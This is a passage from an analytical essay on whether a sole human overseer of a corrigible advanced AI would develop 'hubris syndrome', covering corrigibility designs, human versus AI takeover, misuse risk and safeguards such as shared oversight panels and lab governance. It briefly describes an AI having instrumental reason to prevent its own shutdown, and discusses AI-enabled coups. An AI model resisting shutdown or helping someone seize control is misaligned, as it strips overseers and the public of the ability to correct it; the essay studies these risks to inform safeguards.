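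Li and colleagues' explanation for their result may be more useful for understanding prime ministers than the result itself. They argue that a new role brings new demands, that other people reward behaviour that meets those demands and punish behaviour that doesn't, and that the rewarded behaviour eventually becomes a habit. In their Australian data, new supervisors' workloads rose (*d* = 0.27), and this rise accounted for the growth in their conscientiousness. A supervisor has a boss who notices missed deadlines, but a prime minister with a large majority and a frightened cabinet may find that people reward certainty and don't punish carelessness. The same process could therefore make a prime minister less careful.

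### Whether the traits fade after office

Owen and Davidson expected the syndrome to fade once a leader no longer holds power. Selten is inclined to disagree, based on anecdotes. Laker and colleagues say the World Health Organization implies that such changes are almost always permanent. They seem to mean the ICD's old categories for personality change after suffering. Those categories aren't evidence about whether hubris lasts, because permanence was part of their definition and power was not among the causes they covered.

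The closest systematic evidence again comes from ordinary workers. Li and colleagues cite research in which people became more conscientious when they started their first job and less so when they retired, and another study found a similar fall after unemployment. So at least one trait that increases when people take on a role can decrease when they leave it. Asselmann and colleagues found that some of the changes around promotion were temporary and others lasted a long time. But most of the people they studied had remained in work, and the study did not test what happens when a leader steps down.

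Former leaders are also hard to assess fairly. A retired prime minister can no longer bully ministers or start wars, so several of Owen and Davidson's features have little chance to appear, even if the person hasn't changed since leaving office. Other features may seem to persist for ordinary reasons. For example, someone writing memoirs has a strong incentive to insist that history will prove them right, whatever they privately think.

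Leaders who lose office and later regain it allow a better test. If power causes the traits, they should fade in opposition and return in office. Age is a less plausible explanation for such a repeated pattern than for a single decline. Harold Wilson was Britain's prime minister from 1964 to 1970 and again from 1974 to 1976, and several colleagues kept detailed diaries throughout. Churchill also returned, in 1951, but he was 76 and had already had a stroke, so changes in his second term would be more likely to reflect illness than power.

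## What the syndrome predicts for someone who alone can correct an advanced AI

All five leaders whom Owen and Davidson judged to have hubris syndrome needed other people to carry out their orders and voters or legislators to keep them in office. A person who alone can correct an advanced AI might need neither, which could make hubris more likely and more dangerous. Some people argue instead that such security would remove the fear and rivalry that made past rulers behave badly.

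### An AI whose only goal is to accept correction

An AI is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Earlier researchers tried to give an AI a useful goal and also make it willing to accept shutdown. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that the two will always conflict, so he would leave out the useful goal. His AI would want only to keep its principal, the human in charge of it, informed and able to correct it. It would do anything else only because the principal told it to.

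In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) say that such an AI should accept shutdown and new goals without resistance, explain its reasoning, report its own flaws, and ask for advice before taking any irreversible step. If its principal told it to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what methods to do so, and whether it should point out harm to other people.

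Two of their examples show how little the AI's judgement would count. In one, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. In the other, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history. Potham and Harms class both responses as failures because the AI was pursuing a goal other than keeping the principal in control of it.

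The AI would therefore be only as good as the person instructing it. Potham and Harms accept that this calls for strong governance, including certification of principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. These limits fit awkwardly with the rest of the design, because they would restrain a principal who has become reckless only if the principal couldn't remove them, and then the AI wouldn't be fully corrigible.

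The proposal was still largely theoretical in October 2025, when Harms discussed it with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. No AI company was pursuing it, and almost no experiments had followed. Harms himself called the project "extremely dangerous" and said slowing down AI development would be wiser.

The design doesn't require a single principal, but nothing in it prevents one person from taking the role. Potham and Harms list control by teams or by democratic means as a subject for later research. In *CAST*, a reader somewhat sympathetic to the idea writes that the remaining doubts are about too much concentration of power. One person could also gain sole authority to correct other kinds of obedient AI. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military official could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves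 alone, even in an established democracy.

### What the overseer would have to do

A corrigible AI would make an overseer's work easier, but it couldn't do all of it.

| Duty | What the AI would do | What it would still need from the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve goals | Ask about methods, limits and side effects | Concern for people other than the overseer |
| Order corrections | Report suspected flaws | Willingness to believe the report and act on it |
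| Stop the system | Shut down without protest | Willingness to lose whatever it was producing |
| Hand on authority | Obey the new overseer | Willingness to leave, and a good choice of successor |

Each feature on Owen and Davidson's list would interfere with some of these duties more than others. Contempt for advice (feature 7) would matter most when the AI gave a warning. Ignoring one warning might do little harm, but it would be worse if the overseer grew tired of warnings and told the AI to give fewer, because a corrigible AI would have to obey. One irritated order could leave the overseer uninformed for years. A busy overseer without hubris might also ask for fewer, so an assessor should check which warnings the order stopped. Someone short of time would cut the trivial ones, while someone contemptuous of advice would cut those that questioned their plans.

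Recklessness (12) would show in how the overseer tested new versions before using them. Harms doesn't expect the first attempt to produce a perfectly corrigible AI. He hopes that a nearly corrigible one would still help people find its flaws and improve it step by step, provided it didn't become much more capable in the meantime. For example, he says nobody knows which goal would prevail in an AI that cares 99 per cent about corrigibility and 1 per cent about making paperclips. This method requires the overseer to hold back a more powerful version until people have dealt with the flaws in the current one. An impatient overseer could end up with an AI that no longer accepted correction.

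An overseer who is certain of being vindicated by History (10) would find it harder to admit error. They can order a correction to a fault in the AI's training without embarrassment, but if the AI did exactly what it was told and the result was bad, they have to withdraw their own instruction. Someone who expects vindication can instead treat early failures as necessary steps toward eventual success. Patience is sometimes right, so it would help to know whether the overseer had said beforehand what result would change their mind.

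A messianic view of the work (4) would make it harder to hand over authority. Such an overseer can keep finding reasons why no successor is ready, or can choose a disciple. Thatcher resigned after most of her cabinet had warned her against fighting on, and she could not have governed without them. A sole overseer would not need the support of any such group to stay in control.

The job would also make some features harder to recognise. Feature 8 is an exaggerated belief that one can personally achieve almost anything, but this belief might be nearly true for someone commanding an AI that outperformed every human expert. Feeling answerable to History instead of colleagues (feature 9) isn't much of a symptom if no colleague has any authority. An overseer who held both beliefs and also expected History's approval would meet Owen and Davidson's rule for a diagnosis, but two of the three features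 would describe little more than the job. An assessor would learn more from the warnings, the test records and the arrangements for succession.

### Success, time and constraint

Owen and Davidson linked the syndrome to overwhelming success and to power held for years with minimal constraint. Whether the overseer has had that kind of success depends on how they got the position. Someone who led the first company or country to build such an AI would have had one of the greatest successes in history, but an official appointed by a committee would not.

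Time in power may be the least important condition for the syndrome. An overseer might hold the position for decades, since nothing about the AI would force them to retire, but Owen and Davidson put the onset at about two years or less in four of their five cases, usually near a war or a big election victory. If those dates are roughly right, the overseer could be at risk soon after their first major success. An AI also works quickly, so the overseer might make more important decisions in two years than a prime minister does in a long premiership.

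The position differs most from any ordinary office in how far other people can constrain its holder. A prime minister needs ministers, officials, police and soldiers, any of whom can delay, object, leak or resign. A workforce of obedient AIs would do none of these things. However, an overseer employed by a company would still face directors, courts and the police, and would at first resemble a powerful chief executive. These constraints would fail only if the overseer used the AI to escape them, or if other people came to depend on the AI so heavily that they stopped enforcing them.

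The position could therefore meet all three conditions more fully than any office Owen and Davidson studied. But they drew the conditions from their own cases and never tested whether each one raises the risk, so the match is a reason for concern but doesn't show how large the risk is.

### The argument that secure power improves people

The opposing view is that competition for power corrupts people, and that completely secure power would make most of them better. The argument starts with why past rulers did harm.

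One reason was fear. Monarchs who lost their thrones often risked death or torture for themselves and their families, so they had grounds to treat every rival as an enemy. Another reason was economic need. Russian nobles lived off the labour of their serfs, and some of the worst abuses came when a family faced financial ruin. In the Congo, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised people to make them collect rubber. Ignorance also did enormous damage. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, promised to triple the region's meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered to meet the target that production later collapsed, and he killed himself.

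A ruler with a loyal superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no rival to fear and no need of anybody's labour. The AI could explain what was really happening. It could also make everyone rich at almost no cost to the ruler, so even slight goodwill would be enough for the ruler to let it. Proponents think most people have more goodwill than malice. They cite how people treat children and pets, over whom they have great power. Most look after them, and those who are cruel are seldom happy themselves.

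Proponents also believe that people change more over their lives than we usually assume, and that a ruler might have decades or even centuries to reflect. Critics would still call the ruler a tyrant or a fool, and the ruler could ask the AI whether the criticism was fair. Few people would hold a grudge for centuries, or choose to be remembered as a villain if being a hero were just as easy. A secure ruler would also have little reason to commit to one plan forever and lose the freedom to reconsider. On this view, the values a ruler starts with matter less than how those values develop.

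In 2026, one proponent put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. The proponent put the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because a sadist might get the power. The proponent was very uncertain about these figures, thought the first years could be rough, and would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand it better.

The proponent's case for a single ruler also rests partly on the danger of many people having AIs that can design new weapons or build stronger AIs. One vicious person among them could cause a catastrophe, and preventing this could require surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway. Critics reply that defences would improve too, since other people's AIs could cure an artificial virus or stop a cyberattack. Even if one ruler would be safer than thousands of people with such AIs,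 that would not show that power improves the ruler's character.

### Replies to the argument

Critics also cite Leopold, who ruled the Congo alone from 1885 to 1908 while he was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, answerable in practice to ministers and a parliament. He treated Belgians well while his agents terrorised the Congolese. Historians can rarely compare one person under strong and weak constraint at the same time, and here neither ageing nor a fixed temperament can explain the difference. The case fits unmasking better than acquired change, because Leopold's character can't have changed each time he turned from Belgian business to Congolese. But profit and racism also contributed to the contrast, so constraint may not fully explain it.

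Rulers can also harm people they don't need. The United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, but it still took their land. Proponents answer that a ruler with enough advanced technology would have no reason to take anyone's land. Critics reply that such a ruler would have no practical reason to keep people as they are, and might prefer to replace or remake them.

The claim that slight goodwill would be enough has a similar weakness, because other slight motives would be just as easy to satisfy. A ruler might slightly enjoy dominating people, or want everyone to share a religion. Most rulers would probably also have some goodwill and could act on all of these wishes at once, so people might live in great comfort under rules they hated.

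Critics also doubt that comfort leads to reflection. Many rich people have little to fear and still worry about their status. People often re-examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and an overseer who could have any pleasure might never feel the need. Proponents can fairly reply that worrying about reputation is much milder than fearing execution, and that the easiest way to win admiration would be to treat people well.

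Centuries of reflection would also help only if the overseer never rules out improvement. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a lasting change for the better, and a 1 per cent chance of a decision that prevents any such change, such as ordering the AI never to raise a moral objection again. One of the two will almost certainly happen eventually, and the chance that the improvement comes first is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two in three, however long the overseer lives. The figures are invented, but the example shows that extra time helps only if bad decisions remain reversible.

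### Leaders with nothing to fear

If the hubris account is right, leaders should behave worse the less they are constrained, whether or not they are afraid. If secure power improves people, leaders should behave better the less they have to fear, even if nothing constrains them. Owen and Davidson thought that dictators were especially prone to hubris because so little constrains them. But most dictators also have a lot to fear, so both accounts predict that they will behave badly. A better test is to compare leaders who differ only in how constrained they are, or only in how much they have to fear.

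| | In serious danger if they lose power | Safe if they lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Others can restrain them | Medieval kings with powerful barons | Thatcher, Blair and most other democratic leaders |
| Little restrains them | Most dictators | Leopold in the Congo; a completely secure AI overseer |

None of Owen and Davidson's five leaders risked prison or death by losing office. If the pair's verdicts are right, leaders can develop hubris without fearing for their lives. Proponents of secure power can reply that these leaders still had to fight off rivals. But if rivalry was the cause, they should have changed when their positions were weakest. Lloyd George and Thatcher changed around election victories, and Blair changed while he had a majority of well over 150 seats. Thatcher's last months fit the rivalry account better, because she made her rashest remarks about Europe when her support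 among Conservative MPs was already weakening.

Studies of chief executives offer some evidence about people who can't easily lose their jobs. Those at successful companies worried less about losses, apparently because they felt safe in their jobs, and those who seemed hubristic overpaid most for acquisitions when their boards were weak. Both findings suggest that security makes executives bolder or more careless, though neither study measured how they treated other people. But in one laboratory study, powerful people gave experts' advice more weight when the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, so rivalry may explain some contempt for advice.

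Leopold is the clearest example of a ruler with few constraints and little to fear, and his record in the Congo counts against the idea that such a position brings out the best in people. Proponents can reply that he still wanted money and competed with other colonial powers. No ruler has ever been free of all such pressures, so we can't use history to refute a claim about complete security. But if the claim is right, we might expect leaders to improve at least a little as they become more secure, and there is not much sign that they do.

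The argument for secure power is mainly about cruelty, while hubris syndrome is mainly about bad judgement, so the two sides are also partly discussing different faults. An overseer could wish everyone well and still ignore warnings, skip tests and expect History to approve. Feature 13, putting the moral rightness of a vision before its cost and practicality, may be more dangerous in someone with good intentions. An honest AI could correct bad judgement, as proponents expect, only if the overseer kept asking for its advice and took it seriously. Someone with hubris syndrome would be less likely to do so.

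The two accounts agree more about the start of an overseer's time in power. A new overseer might face rival companies, hostile governments and colleagues who wanted the job, and would not yet feel secure. The argument for secure power predicts bad behaviour in those conditions, and Owen and Davidson's cases suggest that hubris can appear within two years. Yet this is when the overseer would probably decide how much to test the AI, who else could correct it and how a successor would take over. If those decisions were irreversible, becoming wiser later would not help much.

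### Who gets the position

The argument so far has concerned what power does to a typical person, but whoever gets this much power is unlikely to be typical. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first published in January 2025, Tom Davidson (not the psychiatrist who worked with Owen) compares a person who seizes control of the world with an AI that does so. He thinks people willing to seize power are more likely than average to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

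He also concedes that a ruler with dark traits might behave more morally once their power was secure. People with these traits often harm others to get something, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to do so. This would not apply to someone who enjoyed cruelty for its own sake.

A small difference in who seeks power can have a large effect. The proponent who estimated a 1 to 10 per cent risk thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are more common in positions of power. If the figure were 1 per cent and sadists were ten times as likely as anyone else to become the sole overseer, about 9 per cent of overseers would be sadists, close to the top of the proponent's range. If they were thirty times as likely, the share would be about 23 per cent. Nobody knows the right multiple, so the estimate could easily be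 too low, or too high if people choose the overseer carefully.

Tom Davidson's argument applies most strongly to people who take power by force or deception. An overseer appointed after a long career might be much better than average. But the post would attract ambitious candidates, and someone who wanted it badly enough could start as one of several overseers and then remove the others.

He thought that the AI systems of early 2025 were more patient, honest and kind than most people, though he warned that training on automated tasks might make later ones less so. This matters for Harms's design, because if an AI's values really were better than its overseer's, making it completely obedient would remove a useful safeguard. Harms answers that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI good values, and that even slightly wrong ones could be disastrous in a very capable system.

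In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a trade-off between two risks. An AI that pursues its own goals might disempower humanity, while an AI that reliably pursues its operators' goals lets those operators dominate everyone else. They argue that many current methods of aligning AI with human goals reduce the first risk and probably increase the second. A corrigible AI is a clear example, because whoever can correct it can also turn it to a new purpose. They add that plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power", but offer no psychological evidence for this.

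Their distinction between static and dynamic alignment shows why a change in the overseer would matter. A statically aligned AI keeps the goals the overseer has now, even if the overseer later wants something else. A dynamically aligned AI follows the overseer's goals as they change. If an overseer was modest and careful when appointed but contemptuous ten years later, a statically aligned AI would still pursue the modest person's goals, while a dynamically aligned one would serve the contemptuous person.

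Static alignment has its own risk, because the modest person may have made mistakes that people could fix only if the AI were correctable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung associate static alignment with more risk from the AI and dynamic alignment with more risk from its operators. Harms's design is deliberately dynamic. It protects people from errors in the AI's initial goals by letting an overseer correct them, which also exposes people to any later change in the overseer.

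Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that the danger depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it gave weight to everyone's interests, there would in theory be no outsiders for it to harm. When only one person can correct the AI, everyone else is an outsider unless that person decides otherwise.

### What each account predicts

Each account of hubris predicts something different about the overseer, and the predictions differ most when other people lose the ability to stop the overseer.

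| If this account is right | While others can still stop the overseer | Once nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired change | Takes warnings and tests seriously at first, but may get worse after a triumph | Gets worse, or stays bad, even with a good earlier record |
| Selection | Already shows the traits, which others may mistake for boldness | Behaves much as before, with greater consequences |
| Unmasking | Behaves well towards anyone who could retaliate | Changes quickly, in whatever year the restraint ends |
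| Secure power improves people | Is suspicious and competitive | Becomes kinder and more open to criticism over many years |

Choosing the overseer carefully would therefore be enough only if selection explained the whole syndrome. Choosing well would be especially hard if power unmasks traits that leaders already had, because no earlier job would have given the candidate so much freedom, and nobody could have seen how they behaved with it.

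Evidence that power changes personality itself is weak, as studies of managers before and after promotion found mostly small and inconsistent changes. That is only slightly reassuring, because the overseer could behave worse without any change of character. Power can also unmask traits a person already had. This requires only that restraints disappear, and an overseer who no longer needed other people's cooperation would lose many of them at once.

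If an overseer had the same risk as the 44 leaders whom Owen and Davidson assessed, the chance of hubris syndrome would be about 11 per cent. If five overseers served in succession and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one developed it would be 44 per cent. The base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 24 per cent, which would put the chance for five overseers between 23 and 75 per cent. These figures assume Owen and Davidson's verdicts are correct. They also can't be compared directly with the estimate of 1 to 10 per cent, because they give the risk of the syndrome, not of a catastrophe. A hubristic overseer might be lucky, or might do serious harm that stopped well short of disaster.

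### How far the position lies outside any observed case

No leader has ever held power without needing other people. Even the most absolute rulers depended on soldiers to obey them, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce food. They also grew old, and their rivals could wait for them to die. An overseer with a sufficiently advanced AI might escape all of these limits, though it is uncertain whether any AI would make that possible.

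Both sides therefore have to go beyond the evidence. Owen and Davidson's account suggests that if weak constraint is dangerous, having none will be worse. Proponents of secure power suggest that the pattern will reverse, so that power does harm while others can contest it but good once nobody can. This is possible, since psychological effects sometimes level off or reverse at extremes. But they need to explain why the reversal should happen just beyond the range anyone has observed, whereas proponents of the hubris account only have to assume that the existing pattern continues.

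Less extreme versions of the position are easier to judge. If one executive had the final say over a company's AI, but a board could dismiss them and courts could overrule them, the evidence about powerful chief executives would be a reasonable guide. It would become less reliable with each outside check the executive removed. The overseer of an AI that could defeat any government would be in a position so unlike the observed cases that the 11 per cent figure would be little more than a starting guess.

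## Which safeguards to choose

The right safeguard depends on what causes hubris in leaders. If hubristic people are more likely to gain power (selection), the right safeguard is better screening. If holding power makes people hubristic (acquired change), it is limited terms, rotation or removal. If power lets people show hubris they already had (unmasking), it is constraints that never lapse.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether power causes arrogance or reveals it, and that uncertainty is a reason to rely most on lasting constraints. An arrogant leader does less harm if others can overrule them, whether the arrogance came from power or was there all along. But leaders often control their own constraints, because they appoint the directors, dismiss the advisers or rewrite the rules.

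### Screening candidates

Boards may prefer overconfidence, the trait that screening is supposed to catch. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) judged executives' confidence from their stock options and found that companies were more likely to promote overconfident senior executives to CEO. Mature, low-risk companies that might need a new strategy tended to choose such executives and seemed to benefit.

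*Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* presents a mathematical model in which even a board that cares only about the company's value promotes overconfident managers more often than rational ones. To see how this can happen, suppose five cautious managers each earn a steady 5 per cent, while five gamblers each have an even chance of gaining or losing 20 per cent. A gambler will have the best result unless all five lose, which happens only one time in 32.

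The board in the model can correct its mistake later by dismissing chief executives who prove excessively overconfident. There may be nobody who can dismiss the sole overseer of an AI. A race to build advanced AI could also favour gamblers, since a developer who skipped safety tests and got lucky would finish ahead of one who ran them.

Screening can't keep out a founder who builds the AI or an official who seizes it, because nobody selects them. When someone does select the leader, interviewing a candidate's former subordinates makes more sense than analysing the candidate's speeches, because most positive results from a speech test would be false alarms even if the test were 80 per cent accurate.

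### Fixed terms and removal by colleagues

An advantage of a fixed term is that nobody has to diagnose the leader. George W. Bush left office because the American constitution allows a president only two elected terms. The four British prime ministers on Owen and Davidson's list left because their own MPs turned against them. Owen and Davidson's rough dates of onset give some idea of how long each method took to remove a leader once the syndrome had begun.

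| Leader | Supposed onset | How the leader lost power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neville Chamberlain | 1938 | Many of his MPs rebelled or abstained after a failed campaign in Norway, May 1940 | About 2 years |
| Margaret Thatcher | 1988 | Most of her cabinet advised her to withdraw from a leadership contest, November 1990 | 2 to 3 years |
| David Lloyd George | Late 1918 | Conservative MPs voted to leave his coalition, October 1922 | Almost 4 years |
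| George W. Bush | Early 2003 | His second term ended, January 2009 | About 6 years |
| Tony Blair | 1999 | Labour MPs pressed him to set a date for leaving, and he left in June 2007 | About 8 years |

Removal by colleagues worked in all four British cases, but it was slow. Blair had taken Britain into the Iraq War more than four years before he left. His colleagues, like Chamberlain's and Thatcher's, also moved against a leader whose failures or unpopularity were obvious. They might have left in place an equally hubristic leader whose gambles had kept succeeding.

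Colleagues are slow to act partly because the first to object takes the greatest risk. If a minister rebels and nobody follows, the leader can dismiss that minister and promote someone more loyal. The threat of removal may also do harm. Some psychologists argue that leaders who fear losing power are more likely to put themselves first, and the case for a single secure ruler depends on a similar idea.

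Fixed terms would have to be short to prevent the changes that Owen and Davidson describe. An eight-year limit would have removed only Thatcher before the supposed onset. A four-year limit would have removed Blair in 2001, before the invasion of Iraq, but Bush would still have ordered it. A limit that comes too late to prevent the change can still reduce the damage the leader does afterwards.

Leaders can also escape term limits. China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, while Xi Jinping held the office. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, served as prime minister under a successor he had endorsed, and returned as president in 2012. A rule is therefore stronger if the leader can't change it or choose a successor.

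Dismissing an overseer would accomplish nothing if the AI kept accepting that person's corrections. Whoever has the legal power to remove an overseer must therefore also be able to cancel the overseer's access without the overseer's help.

### Independent directors

Some of the best evidence that constraints work comes from American companies. After accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the stock exchanges changed their rules at about the same time. Listed companies now needed a majority of independent directors on their boards and an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. Some companies already met these requirements, and others had to change.

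Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used this difference to test whether independent directors restrain overconfident chief executives. An earlier version of the study, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), describes their measure of overconfidence. Chief executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Once the shares are worth much more than that price, an executive whose wealth already depends on the company should usually cash in. One who keeps the options is betting that the shares will rise further. The researchers classed the top quarter on this measure as overconfident, using about 22,000 annual observations of companies between 1992 and 2012.

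Before the reforms, overconfident executives invested more aggressively than their peers. Afterwards they cut investment and risk, paid higher dividends and made more successful acquisitions, and their companies became more profitable and valuable. These changes didn't appear at companies that had already met the requirements. Other parts of the law, such as tougher penalties for fraud, applied to both groups, so if those penalties had restrained the executives, the companies that already had independent boards should have changed too.

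The companies that had to change may still have differed in other ways. For example, they might have invested more heavily in the technology boom of the late 1990s and had more to cut when it ended. Executives can also make profits look better through accounting choices, so the improvement in profitability is less convincing than the fall in investment. And holding on to options is a sign of optimism, which need not come with contempt or a messianic manner.

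Still, the result is encouraging. The researchers found that an executive's overconfidence tends to be stable over time, so the new boards apparently changed what these executives did without making them any less confident. This suggests that boards can act as a standing constraint, limiting the harm from hubris without curing it.

Lawsuits may have a similar effect. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues) reports that investors were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, though less so under better governance. Overconfident chief executives also seemed to become more careful after a suit. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, so it offers little protection against an irreversible mistake.

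Independent directors fail when they are independent in name only. Most of Enron's directors came from outside the company, yet *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* describes its board as permissive and prone to groupthink. Directors usually depend on the chief executive for information and sometimes for their seats. A board supervising a person in sole control of advanced AI would need its own technical staff and direct access to test results, and someone other than that person would have to appoint its members.

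### Accountability, frank advisers and humility

The three studies in *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) suggest that powerful leaders act less selfishly when they expect to have to explain their actions. This accountability made less difference to leaders with little power.

Even a right to complain may help. In another experiment, 101 Dutch business students each believed they were leading three subordinates, and divided 500 points between themselves and the subordinates. The points were entries in a prize draw, and an equal share was 125. Leaders who could fire, reprimand and reward their subordinates kept an average of 207 points if the rules gave subordinates no say, but only 165 if the rules let them object. Leaders without those powers kept an average of 177 and 170 respectively. The subordinates didn't exist, so none ever objected,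 and merely expecting to hear from them seems to have been enough to restrain the more powerful leaders.

What leaders have to explain also matters. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied financial decisions under moral hazard, where the person who takes a risk doesn't bear all the losses. They distinguish accountability for results from accountability for the procedure used to reach a decision. Accountability for procedure made people's decisions less selfish and reduced the harmful effects of power.

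Before each major order, an overseer could record the warnings received, the reasons for going ahead anyway, and what result would show that the order was a mistake. Reviewers could then judge the decision without knowing how it turned out, so they wouldn't mistake a lucky gamble for good judgement.

These experiments measured selfishness over a short period, and selfishness is not the same as hubris. They show that the same kind of person can behave differently under different rules, as unmasking would predict, but they can't show whether ten years of accountability would stop a leader's character from changing.

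Owen's preferred safeguard, the toe-holder, is a more personal form of accountability. This frank adviser can act years before colleagues are ready to rebel, and in private, so the leader can give way without losing face. But the adviser can only persuade. John Hoskyns told Thatcher in 1981 that she was breaking the rules of good leadership, and he left Downing Street the following year. Advisers also retire or die, as Whitelaw and Louis Howe did, and a leader who has grown contemptuous of advice is unlikely to look for another critic. The safeguard would be stronger if a board chose the adviser and the adviser could take ignored warnings to it.

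Personal humility requires no resources and a rival can't take it away, but a personality change brought on by power would destroy it just when the leader needed it, and the leader might not notice. Humility is most useful early on, when a leader who still has it can accept limits that will bind them later. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, and his successors followed his example for more than 140 years. Then Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, and Americans turned the custom into law in 1951. A modest overseer of advanced AI should adopt a binding rule from the start instead of relying on custom.

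### Five overseers instead of one

The most obvious alternative to sole correction authority is to share it. Suppose five people oversee an AI, and each has an 11 per cent chance of developing hubris syndrome, the rate implied by Owen and Davidson's verdicts. If the risks are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of the five change is:

*P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.11^k × 0.89^(5 − k)*

Here *C(5, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. The chance that none of the five overseers changes is 0.89⁵, or 56 per cent, so the chance that at least one changes is 44 per cent. The chance that three or more change is only about 1 per cent.

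Whether sharing control helps depends on how many overseers must agree. Overseers whom power has changed could do harm by forcing through a bad order or by blocking a good one, such as a necessary correction.

| Who must agree to an order | Changed overseers can force a bad order | Changed overseers can block a good order |
|---|---|---|
| A sole overseer | 11% | 11% |
| Any one of five | 44% | Less than 0.01% |
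| Three of five | 1% | 1% |
| Four of five | 0.07% | 10% |
| All five | Less than 0.01% | 44% |

If five overseers decide by majority, the risks of a bad order and of a blocked correction are each about a tenth of what they would be with a sole overseer. Compared with a sole overseer, letting any one of the five give orders alone makes it four times as likely that someone could give a bad order, and requiring all five to agree makes it four times as likely that someone could block a correction.

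The five could use different rules for different orders. Any one of them might be allowed to pause the AI for three days, while a majority could extend the pause or correct a fault. It might take four to make the AI more powerful, loosen its restrictions or change the rules themselves. An overseer whose personality had changed could still order needless pauses, so the rules should limit how often one person can do so. Two such overseers could block an upgrade, but a delay is usually easier to put right than a reckless upgrade.

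Governments have long shared power this way. Switzerland's seven federal ministers make decisions together, by majority if necessary, and the presidency passes to a different minister each year. A president who became overbearing would still have only one vote in seven and would have to give up the presidency within a year.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the overseers' risks are independent. In most of Owen and Davidson's cases, the change came near a war or a big election victory. Five people overseeing the same AI would go through the same successes and crises. They would probably hear the same praise, read the same reports and lose the same outside restraints at the same time.

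Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the panel has a great triumph. Each overseer has a 45 per cent chance of changing after a triumph and a 2.5 per cent chance without one. Each person's overall risk is still 11 per cent, but the chance that a majority changes rises to about 8 per cent, from about 1 per cent if the overseers changed independently. If all five always changed together, the chance of a changed majority would be 11 per cent, and sharing control would bring no benefit. The triumph figures are invented, but they show how quickly shared pressures can reduce the benefit of having several overseers.

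One dominant overseer can have the same effect. If the other four owe their places to that person, or get used to agreeing, all five votes will reflect one person's opinion. To keep the risks as separate as possible, different institutions should appoint the overseers, their terms should end in different years, and each should have their own staff. None should have a say in choosing or dismissing another.

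### What the leading laboratories have in place

No leading laboratory has announced a panel like this. As of late 2026, the nearest equivalents at Anthropic and OpenAI are company boards and outside evaluators, and only the boards could remove a chief executive.

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes the governance arrangements in Anthropic's filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The trust could therefore choose directors willing to dismiss or overrule a chief executive whose personality had changed. Public shareholders couldn't choose such directors themselves, because the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else through a single share. The founders lose this control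 if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

The trust's power has no end date, but amendments are possible, so its value as a safeguard depends on whether the founders could push through an amendment the trustees opposed. Control by seven founders is safer than control by one if they are willing to outvote each other. But they built the same company and shared its success, so their risks of personality change are unlikely to be independent.

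Anthropic has also begun to give employee-like access to an outside team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals are justified.

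The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders rarely get to contradict a company using its own private data. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

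Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because American bank regulators can order a bank to change its practices and can remove its officers, while METR can do neither. Before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority over the company that it couldn't revoke, and that some METR staff had close social ties to people at AI companies. The right to publish partly answers this objection, since expelling evaluators after a critical report would attract attention, though a leader who despised criticism might do so anyway.

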